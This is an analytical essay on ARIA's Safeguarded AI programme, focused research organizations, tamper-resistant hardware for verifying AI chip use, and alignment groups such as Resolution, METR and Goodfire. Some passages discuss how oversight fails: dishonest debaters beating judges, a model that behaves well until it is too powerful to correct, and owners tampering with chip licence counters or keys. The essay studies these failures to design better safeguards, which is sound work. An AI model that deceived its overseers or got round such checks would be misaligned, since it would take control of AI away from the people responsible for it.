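Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) already pays teams to write security software with machine-checked proofs. This work came out of its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out in 2024 to show that powerful AI could operate under mathematical guarantees and changed course twice in under two years. ARIA has also paid Convergent Research to train founders of British FROs, including a team that wanted to build hardware for checking how people use AI chips.

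ARIA is an independent public body created by a 2022 Act of Parliament. By March 2026 it had 86 staff and had committed more than £500 million to over 200 research teams (ARIA, *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, 2026). Like DARPA, it relies on programme directors, who fund separate teams and redirect or stop their work as results come in. Directors usually serve three years and can stay for two more (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, previously created a DARPA programme that put formally verified software into a helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

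### What Safeguarded AI set out to prove

David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

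One of ARIA's examples is balancing an electricity grid. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose an AI system corrects the frequency using batteries, and the specification requires it to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50. If d is the deviation now, a very simple world model might give the deviation one second later as

d′ = 0.5d + w

Here the batteries remove half the deviation, and w is a random disturbance of at most 0.1 hertz in either direction. If d is at most 0.2, then d′ is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. A grid that starts within 0.2 hertz of its target therefore always stays there. This proof covers every possible sequence of such disturbances.

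The range of 0.2 hertz is a simple certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Real grids are too complicated for anyone to find certificates by hand, so the plan was for AI to search for them and a small trusted program to check them.

The proof applies only to the model. If a large power station failed and cut the frequency by 0.5 hertz in a second, a grid already 0.2 hertz below its target would end up 0.6 hertz below it. The grid would break its limit even though the proof was correct, because the model didn't include the power station. Dalrymple's programme called for models that could represent several kinds of uncertainty, and specifications that limited the probability of harm. These help with risks the modeller has thought of.

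The programme planned to combine its components into a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes this as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as running a grid or planning clinical trials. This would avoid part of the alignment problem, because if a gatekeeper allowed only actions that came with a proof, operators wouldn't need to know the underlying AI's goals. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. But a gatekeeper needs a world model, and nobody knows how to write one for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

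### Two changes of course

The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA funded many teams for the tools and applications, but planned a single £18 million grant for machine learning, to go to one new or existing non-profit. That was nearly a third of the programme's budget and more than either of the British FROs received. Up to five teams were to get three and a half months of funding to write full proposals, and applications for the grant closed on 1 October 2025.

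ARIA never awarded the £18 million for the non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought AI companies would soon develop most of the abilities the non-profit would have worked on. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA put the money into the tools instead.

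Events since then support the decision. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and proofs about 123 software libraries. A new non-profit with £18 million would still have been hiring when AI companies overtook it.

Early in 2026, ARIA also moved the applications work to cybersecurity. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on grids, supply chains and similar systems, though existing projects continued to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team led by the startup HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

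This second change affected the programme's purpose more. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available, and it now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful AI without one. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now tries to make society more resilient to AI by securing important software. It still assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but it no longer expects to change how companies deploy their most powerful models.

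### The toolkit and the security projects

Several groups of teams are building the largest remaining piece, an open-source toolkit. Theorists are defining a common language for models of systems as different as software and power grids. Others are designing a database of programs, specifications and proofs that lets many AI agents work on it at once and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. A third group studies how people can review what the agents produce, and social scientists study who should decide which risks are acceptable.

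Ammann argues that existing proof software was built for people, not for large numbers of AI agents. These tools have worked better than that suggests, since Claude used Lean and Rocq to produce its long proofs of 2026. But the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too big for Kevin Buzzard's own computer, so better infrastructure would be useful.

In the security projects, "blue teams" write software with proofs of its most important security properties, and a separate "red team" attacks it. The funding call offered £2.5–3.5 million to each blue team and £2–3 million to the red team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. ARIA is funding eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. At the advertised amounts, the eight would cost roughly £20–28 million, between a third and a half of the programme's budget.

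The programme ends in December 2027. Applications for this call closed on 1 July 2026 and the teams work in eight-week sprints, so they will have time for at most nine. That is enough to verify a component, but probably not to get it into widespread use.

### The FRO residency

In 2024 ARIA chose nine organizations, which it calls Activation Partners, to help turn research into practical results. One of them, Convergent Research, used the money to run a residency for people who wanted to found an FRO in Britain. Its *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* asked for projects costing £10–14 million over three to five years. Each project had to be one that ARIA's own programmes couldn't fund or one that needed a new organization.

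More than 90 proposals arrived within weeks (Shah, 2026, *One year of Activation Partners*). Convergent interviewed the best applicants, held a final day in May 2025 and admitted five teams. Each participant could receive £20,000 over six months and keep an existing job, since the work took about 20 hours a week. If each team had two founders, the stipends came to about £200,000, a small sum for ARIA to spend before choosing where to put £21 million.

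The teams presented their plans at the National Theatre in London in December. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists the topics as corals, brain connectivity, ecological forecasting, environmental data and "Hardware for trustworthy AI". ARIA's newsletter *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation* describes the hardware project as verifiable hardware that would help ensure AI safety. Neither announcement names the hardware team or describes its design in more detail.

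ARIA did not fund the hardware team. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) reports that the awards went to Meridial, the brain-imaging FRO, and to Echo Labs, for ecological forecasting. ARIA hasn't explained the choice. Convergent's portfolio had not grown by September 2026, so the team had not become a Convergent FRO by another route. Other funding exists for this kind of work. For example, the funder behind Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* expected to award at least $2 million.

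### What trustworthy hardware would do

Governments and AI companies may want to know how a rival is using its AI chips without relying on the rival's word. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on a 2024 workshop to review how chips could help. A chip could report how much computation it had done, and on what. It could also prove where it was or which other chips it was connected to, or be designed not to work without a licence.

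The licence is the easiest to follow step by step. A simple version would work like this:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each chip a unique number and a regulator's public key. With the key, the chip can recognize the regulator's digital signature but can't forge it.
2. The regulator signs a short message, such as "chip 4821, licence 17, 10^21 operations". The owner can load it from a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online.
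3. The chip checks the signature and its own number, and makes sure that it hasn't used licence 17 before. It then adds 10^21 to an internal counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so this licence would last about 11.6 days at full speed. A group of 100,000 chips with one licence each could perform 10^26 operations in total. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than that number.

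The counter can't show whether a company used its allowance to train one very large model or to answer customers' questions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that training a leading model requires very fast connections between chips. If the chips encrypted those connections, a regulator could limit how many chips could work together and allow larger groups only for approved projects. Developers would then have a reason to look for ways to train over slower connections.

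A chip with its own secret key could also sign a report of how many operations it had run, or the result of an auditor's test, without revealing the model. Location checks use a similar exchange, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. Foster (2025), a member of Congress, proposes these checks to Congress in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* as a way to stop chip smuggling.

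Cryptographers can prove some facts about a computation in software alone, but doing so takes far too much computing power for AI. This is one reason Dalrymple and Ammann favoured new hardware in IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They proposed a tamper-proof enclosure containing the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor", which could check claims about the chip's work and, if the parties wanted, enforce them. ARIA also commissioned a three-part study of such devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the greatest advantage in agreements between governments, because the processor could support claims about what a chip will do as well as what it has done. For example, a promise that a chip will not exceed a limit is credible if the processor would block it from doing so.

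### Tampering

The owner of a chip has physical access to it and may have years to attack it. Anyone who reset the counter or extracted the secret key could get an unlimited licence or sign false reports. O'Gara and colleagues think the protection may have to withstand attacks by governments, a much higher standard than most commercial hardware has to meet.

An enclosure that can be opened is still useful if opening it leaves a mark that inspectors can find. Suppose a country has altered 1% of its 100,000 chips. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, because the chance that none of the 300 is altered is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This could work under a treaty that gave inspectors access to data centres. Smuggled chips need a lock that holds without inspections, because inspectors wouldn't know where to find them.

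### Chip makers, privacy and government power

Since Nvidia dominates AI chip design and TSMC makes most of the chips, persuading a few companies would cover most of the market. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two reasons the companies might agree. Governments that could see where chips were might allow exports to more countries, and a company could enforce its own terms, for example by stopping customers from linking cheap gaming chips together to train AI. O'Gara and colleagues admit that officials would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing export controls. But a customer might prefer a rival's chip if a foreign government could refuse to renew the licence on this one, so companies will probably wait for a law that applies to all of them.

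New hardware can also take years to reach data centres, and older chips would lack it. Some mechanisms may need only a software update that uses security features already in the chips. These would be faster to deploy but easier to break.

Companies worry that reports will leak trade secrets, and narrow reports are a good way to address this. For example, a chip could confirm that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without revealing the data, the method or the exact total.

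Misuse by governments is a more serious problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They say the rules could be confined to a tiny group of users, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were advanced data-centre chips. The regulator also learns nothing about the owner's work from the licence described above. But a government that can refuse a licence can shut down a critic's AI company without watching anyone. A design could require signatures from several independent bodies, or from more than one country, so that no single official could do this.

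The proposal is for researchers to develop the tools now so that governments can later choose whether to use them. This is reasonable, since it would be too late to start in a crisis. But once the lock is in every chip, a later government can use it for purposes its designers opposed.

### One team or many

ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI programme cheaply. It dropped its largest planned award, worth £18 million, and lost only the money spent on a few short proposal contracts. The teams building tools kept their contracts. If ARIA had made the award a few months earlier, it would have had to close a new non-profit or find it another purpose. Convergent can also stop an FRO early, but it isn't known to have done so.

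A programme can also pay one group to build a system and another to attack it, which is useful in security work because engineers tend to miss the flaws in their own designs. It can involve theorists, economists and pharmaceutical companies without anyone having to leave their job.

But the toolkit has to work as one product. Its database depends on the theorists' language, and its interfaces depend on both, so a late change to the language affects teams in several institutions. When Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich developed Lean 4, they could change the language and the software around it together. Ammann can press the teams to cooperate, but she can't assign one team's engineers to another team's problems, as an FRO's chief executive could.

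ARIA therefore matched organizational forms to the work rather badly. It planned a single organization for the machine learning work, which AI companies were about to do anyway, and divided the toolkit, which needs a permanent owner, among many teams. Dividing the toolkit was more reasonable in 2024 than it looks now, because the theory was unsettled and several groups could explore it better than one. Once the theory settles, the argument for a single team becomes stronger. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance after 2027 as open questions.

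An FRO could take over the toolkit. *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (Convergent Research, 2025) presents agencies and FROs as complementary, with an agency identifying a gap and an FRO filling it. The British residency took about 15 months from its first webinar to the launch of two organizations. ARIA would have had to start in about October 2026 to have a successor ready by the same route in January 2028. It could still prepare one more quickly by choosing a group that already works on the toolkit.

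Hardware needs both a single full-time team and outsiders who try to break what it builds, as ARIA's red team does with security software. A single team suits the work because the enclosure, the processor and its software have to fit together, and an attacker needs only one weak point. An award of £14 million over four years, or £3.5 million a year, would pay for perhaps 15 people and their equipment. They could build a working prototype and publish the design and the results of the attacks for governments to evaluate. Getting the design into the chips that AI companies buy would still depend on Nvidia and its rivals, or on a law.

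## Alignment groups that took other forms

Most groups that work on AI alignment are not FROs. Resolution, a non-profit with $160 million and no closing date, is looking for principled reasons to trust AI systems more capable than people. METR, also a non-profit, tests AI companies' models and checks their safety claims. Goodfire is a company that sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

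### Resolution

Resolution's founders had previously funded many small projects. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to the fund, describes its topics as ranging from cryptography to cognitive science.

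In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues took the opposite approach and started one large organization with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent, the name used in Clark's *Import AI 461* (2026). Two weeks later Irving announced that it had been renamed Resolution, because a formal verification startup had begun using the name Sequent about a month before they did.

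Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, confirmed a grant to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution will receive $108 million, and a further $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing. An FRO's go/no-go point should test whether the research is working, but these conditions cover only hiring and computing. The full $160 million is about 40% of what Convergent has raised for all its organizations.

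Resolution had nearly 30 staff after its first couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and wants 40 to 80 within two years. At $300,000 per person-year, 60 people would cost $18 million a year, and the base grant would last six years. The grant will probably run out sooner, because Resolution pays well above non-profit norms and plans to spend heavily on AI services and computing. If the early work succeeds, Resolution hopes to raise at least $1 billion more.

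### Why test results may not be enough

AI companies mostly train a model, look for bad behaviour and correct what they find, so they learn how it behaves in the situations they tested. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects a bigger jump when models become more capable than the people judging them, and he wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system.

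The companies plan to have AI systems help supervise other AI systems, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. A model that lies should lose, because its opponent can point out the lie.

Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested debate by having people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Some debaters won with long, complicated false arguments in which neither side could find the mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. The whole argument has a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100), but an honest opponent can't name a bad step, so a judge who asks for one will side with the dishonest debater. Irving says researchers have no good solution, and that the problem could affect every kind of scalable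 oversight.

Resolution's theorists want to describe such training methods mathematically and prove when they work. One possible result is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training time and data. Theorists have proved similar guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to change that. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train models so that the assumptions are closer to the truth. Like ARIA's power-grid proofs, these guarantees will cover only a mathematical model of the system, so Resolution also wants experiments to test the theory.

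Timaeus brought singular learning theory, which relates a model's training data to the structures that form inside it. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI to early steam engines, which people needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. Irving and his co-founders think this theory could show when to intervene during training, and that research on oversight could show what to aim for.

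### Why one organization, and why automate

Resolution's founders expect work on each of these subjects to help with the others, and think separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two to three years away, so groups that shared results every six months would have only four to six exchanges before then. AI companies may also refuse to share their strongest models with a group that can't protect them, and a large organization can spread the cost of security over many projects.

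Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problem of access. They stayed outside because they may find that alignment is very hard, and outsiders can be more vocal about bad news. They also think the companies' safety research has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental. A single large non-profit could narrow in the same way, so Resolution lets its research directors decide whom to hire and what to work on. The founders admit that they may draw experienced researchers away from smaller groups, and have set aside a small part of the grant for outside work.

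Much of the budget will pay for AI systems that do research. Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than experiments because a model can learn from whether its proof is correct. Theory and experiments also reveal different mistakes, so using both should screen out more false progress.

There is some evidence that automation works on well-defined problems. Anthropic gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to reduce, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Benchmarks already measured those failures, but Resolution has to decide which definitions and theorems are worth pursuing, and its founders say today's models are worse at this than the best people.

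Irving has also co-written a paper on why automated alignment research is harder than it looks. When developers make a mistake in trying to make a model more capable, the model turns out weak and they eventually notice and fix the problem, but a mistake in alignment could produce a model that behaves well until it is too powerful to correct.

### Could Resolution have been an FRO?

Convergent asks founders what they will build, but Resolution has no single answer. Its founders describe a portfolio of bets that could all fail, and its final research topics depend on which research directors they hire. A success might be a training method or a proof that a popular method can't work. Irving wants to celebrate both equally, as complexity theorists do with their results about why P versus NP is hard. Nobody can schedule such a discovery for a particular year. A five-year term wouldn't add much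 urgency, since Irving expects superintelligence sooner than that.

Parts of the agenda could still become products. Irving imagines a map of how training can go right or wrong, made of perhaps 1,000 copies of a small model, saved at points where its development could branch. Other researchers could try their methods on it. He also regrets knowing of no website that tracks how well models do on tasks without checkable answers. A fixed-term team could build the map or such a website, and donors could see whether it had finished.

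That team would lose Resolution's main advantage, the freedom to abandon a subject and follow a better idea. It could publish somewhat more freely, and could release everything if it used only public models. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with other groups but isn't sure how this would fit with the security it needs for access to the strongest models.

### METR

Beth Barnes later founded METR, which started inside the Alignment Research Center and became an independent non-profit in December 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least 15 evaluations since March 2023, including three of Chinese models done without the developers' involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six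 months, more than the total budgets of the largest ordinary FROs.

METR has recently gained much closer access. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people now have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools.

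Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Goodfire. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

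### Why evaluation has no end date

Unlike a proof library, a safety evaluation goes out of date when a company trains a new model or changes how it uses an existing one. METR has therefore begun to assess whole companies as well as single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers how several developers use and monitor AI internally, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model.

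Repetition also makes each report more informative, because an evaluator needs to know a company well to challenge it on points such as whether its models have crossed a warning threshold. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when it reviewed the section on automated research in the August 2026 report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

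Readers often can't check such judgements themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to trust its conclusions. That trust depends on METR's past work, and a new organization with a five-year life would have little past work until near the end.

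A closing date would also weaken an evaluator's independence. Staff who knew their jobs would end in a year might hesitate to criticize a company that could hire them. A company that disliked an evaluator's questions could wait for the evaluator to close.

### How independent is METR?

METR's permanence doesn't settle whether it is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The October terms came after these criticisms and give METR a right to publish but not a right to stay, so the point about authority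 still stands.

Taking no money from the companies at least removes one conflict of interest. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund with a legal right of access would address both the conflict of interest and the evaluators' lack of authority, but only a government could create that right.

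Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A fixed-term FRO could build open tests and the software to run them, so that METR, Accenture and a government could examine the same model and compare results. METR's small embedded team has less time for this engineering. But developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so somebody would have to keep writing new ones and hold some back. The FRO would also have no access to unreleased models and would need evaluators to tell it which tests were useful.

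### Goodfire

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a social purpose alongside profit. It started in San Francisco in 2024 and has raised about $207 million, including $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors expect it to grow for many years, so it has no planned end date.

Its early product shows what interpretability tools do. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) that individually mean little to a person. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from tens of thousands. One feature might respond to legal language and another to flattery. Turning a feature up or down changes what the model writes.

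Goodfire sold access to such features through a platform called Ember. It also publishes research, and in January 2025 it released its autoencoders for two Llama models. The platform's code and Goodfire's client work stay private, so outsiders can study the released features but can't learn which methods failed on a client's model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led from Northeastern University in Boston, is an open alternative to Goodfire. The US National Science Foundation gave it $9 million in 2024. NDIF runs large open models on shared computers. Researchers use its free software, NNsight, to write short programs that read or change the numbers at a chosen point in a model, and NDIF runs the programs and returns the results. This gives students the same access to very large models that well-funded laboratories have, and lets other researchers rerun the experiments. NDIF's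 users interpret the results themselves, whereas Goodfire's customers pay for labelled features and expert help.

NDIF can study only models that their developers have released. A company can win contracts to examine private models, and Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI may let it see systems that academics can't. But Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's main rivals owns part of the company assessing it. Competing companies would find it easier to trust a non-profit, because it has no shareholders.

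An interpretability FRO could also publish its failures and keep its tools free, but it would struggle to match Goodfire's pay. It would need a goal that stayed useful when research methods changed. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. A team that had promised a year earlier to build the best possible autoencoders might have spent the rest of its term on a tool researchers no longer wanted. Software like NNsight is a safer goal because researchers need to read and change a model's internal numbers whichever theory they are testing. NDIF's shared computers would still need money every year after the software was finished.

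## Which alignment and verification projects fit

Convergent Research advises applicants not to found an FRO if a laboratory, company or other existing organization could do the project without changing it much. That advice screens out many weak proposals, but it doesn't cover who will maintain the product later or whether AI will overtake the team, and both have mattered a great deal since 2021. A fuller test needs seven questions, each based on a success or failure in an actual case.

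### Seven questions

- Can the founders describe the product in advance? E11 Bio promised a mouse brain map for $100 million, so anyone can see how far it still has to go. Resolution couldn't make a promise like that, because its topics depend on the research directors it hires.
- Does the work need one engineering team for years? Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich could redesign Lean and the software around it together, while ARIA split its toolkit among teams that have to negotiate every change. Bun is a warning about overestimating the work, since one engineer and Claude did in 11 days what looked like a year's work for three people.
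- Will many people use it who wouldn't pay for it? EvE Bio's drug data and Lean both pass. Forest Neurotech is more doubtful, because two of its founders soon raised $252 million for a company with a similar aim.
- Is nobody else about to build it? ARIA nearly spent £18 million on machine learning that AI companies were going to do anyway.
- Can outsiders measure progress? The number has to match the goal. Parallel Squared Technology Institute reports how many samples fit in one run, but its goal is a lower cost per cell.
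- Who will keep it up afterwards? People using AI models found six faults in Lean's kernel and the software around it in one summer. Lean FRO fixed the most alarming one within an hour of the report because it was still paying people who knew the code.
- Will it arrive in time to matter? The five brain maps that Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne proposed would be complete at the end of 2031, even with a start in January 2027.

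Some answers matter more than others. If the founders can't describe the product, or someone else is about to make it, more money won't turn the project into a good FRO. A missing maintainer is easier to fix, because donors can insist on one before funding the project. Timing matters most for projects that produce nothing useful until the end.

In this table, "yes" always favours an FRO.

| Project | Clear product | One team for years | Users who wouldn't pay | Nobody else building it | Measurable progress | Upkeep likely | In time | Overall fit |
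|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistants and checkers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Good |
| Specifications for neglected software | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Good, if someone funds upkeep |
| Hardware that verifies AI use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Good, for a prototype |
| Brain maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unlikely | Good for neuroscience, weak for alignment |
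| Open interpretability and evaluation tools | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Good, for a narrow product |
| Evaluation as a service | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Poor |
| Alignment theory | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Poor |

### Proof assistants and independent checkers

Lean does well on nearly every question, partly because de Moura and Ullrich had a working system, devoted users and a large library before any donor paid for an FRO. A team starting a new proof assistant would spend its five years trying to catch up with Mathlib. An FRO therefore suits a proof assistant that people already depend on and that its developers can no longer support.

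Rocq may be the next candidate. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are written in it, and in March 2026 an AI model found seven ways to prove a falsehood in it. Whether Rocq needs an FRO depends on how well its current developers can keep up with such discoveries. Writing an independent checker alone is too small a job for an FRO. Chris Bailey wrote the nanoda kernel without an organization behind him, so a grant to one or two people would make more sense.

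The case for funding a proof assistant this way would weaken if companies that use Lean signed long contracts to pay for its engineers, because philanthropists could then spend their money elsewhere. It would also weaken if AI could easily move a library the size of Mathlib from one proof assistant to another, because losing any one system would then do much less damage.

### Specifications for neglected software

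A smaller version of the Great Refactor, which would write specifications and tests for a few hundred neglected libraries, fits a focused research organization well. The number of libraries whose maintainers adopt the results would be a fair measure of progress and hard to inflate.

The project's one serious weakness is the yearly cost of rechecking new releases, so donors should require a signed agreement with a long-term funder before launch. They should also find out early whether maintainers want the help. According to Convergent, a gift of $1 million or more can pay a prospective founding team to work full-time on a project's main risks while it writes the full proposal. That would be enough to try the work on 20 libraries. If only a handful of maintainers accepted the specifications, the full project would probably fail however good its software was. The project would also become unnecessary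 if the large technology companies agreed to verify the libraries they share and recheck them at every release.

### Hardware that verifies AI use

A tamper-resistant device for checking how people use AI chips is probably the best candidate among projects that nobody has yet run as an FRO. It calls for a single team, and the founders can describe the prototype exactly. They could measure progress by how much time and money hired attackers need to break it. Neither chip makers nor their customers have much reason to pay for the device unless a law or treaty requires it.

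A prototype would still be years from use in data centres, but Marblestone and Gamick don't expect an FRO to bring its technology into general use within its lifetime, only to point towards a new way of working. That standard suits this case, because negotiators could judge a treaty's verification rules much better if they had a tested device to examine.

The hardware would matter less if checks that need only a software update on existing chips withstood serious attack, because those checks would be cheaper and available sooner. If Nvidia built its own device, an independent team would be more useful attacking it than building another. The prototype would have no users if governments showed no interest in agreements that need verification.

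### Brain maps

Brain mapping suits a focused research organization about as well as proof assistants do, except on timing. E11's product is exact, needs several kinds of specialist, and would serve thousands of neuroscientists. Donors who care about neuroscience or medicine have good reason to support it.

Alignment is a weak reason to do so, since Geoffrey Irving's most likely date for superintelligence falls before the maps would be finished, let alone turned into a training method. The case would be stronger if E11 imaged a cubic millimetre with nearly every neuron tagged by the end of 2027, if it mapped the hypothalamus and its neighbours first, or if there were good evidence that AI progress was slowing.

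### Interpretability and evaluation tools

After the disappointment with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability FRO should promise general software for studying models, not the best version of one technique. An FRO building evaluation tools would face more competition from AI companies. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes testing models with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long adversarial conversations to draw out bad behaviour. But companies have less reason to build tests that would embarrass them or to let outsiders decide what counts as a failure, and an independent team could do both. Tests become too easy as models improve, so someone would need to keep updating them after the FRO's term ended. An FRO would add little if the companies' own tools became a standard that outsiders could inspect and extend.

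Evaluation itself is a service with no end point, because each new model needs testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a typical timetable. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, 18 days after it first got access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

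A permanent evaluator with pooled funding suits this work much better than an FRO. An FRO would fit only if a government decided to run evaluations itself. The FRO could then build the testing system and hand it over to the government, which would be a ".gov" ending in Convergent's scheme.

### Alignment theory

Published proofs need little upkeep, but theory does poorly on most of the other questions. Nobody can list the theorems in advance or say when they will be proved, and it is hard to tell whether the work is going well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks in managing AI risk depend on philosophical argument and have no practical way to test answers against experience.

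A flexible institute like Resolution is the right home for that work. Any part of the theory that became precise enough for engineers to take over would belong elsewhere. Irving's proposed map of how training can go right or wrong is already nearly that precise.

### What AI agents can already do

These verdicts assume that people do most of the work, which is already less true than it was when most FROs started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the company's researchers' tasks without human help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to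 agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

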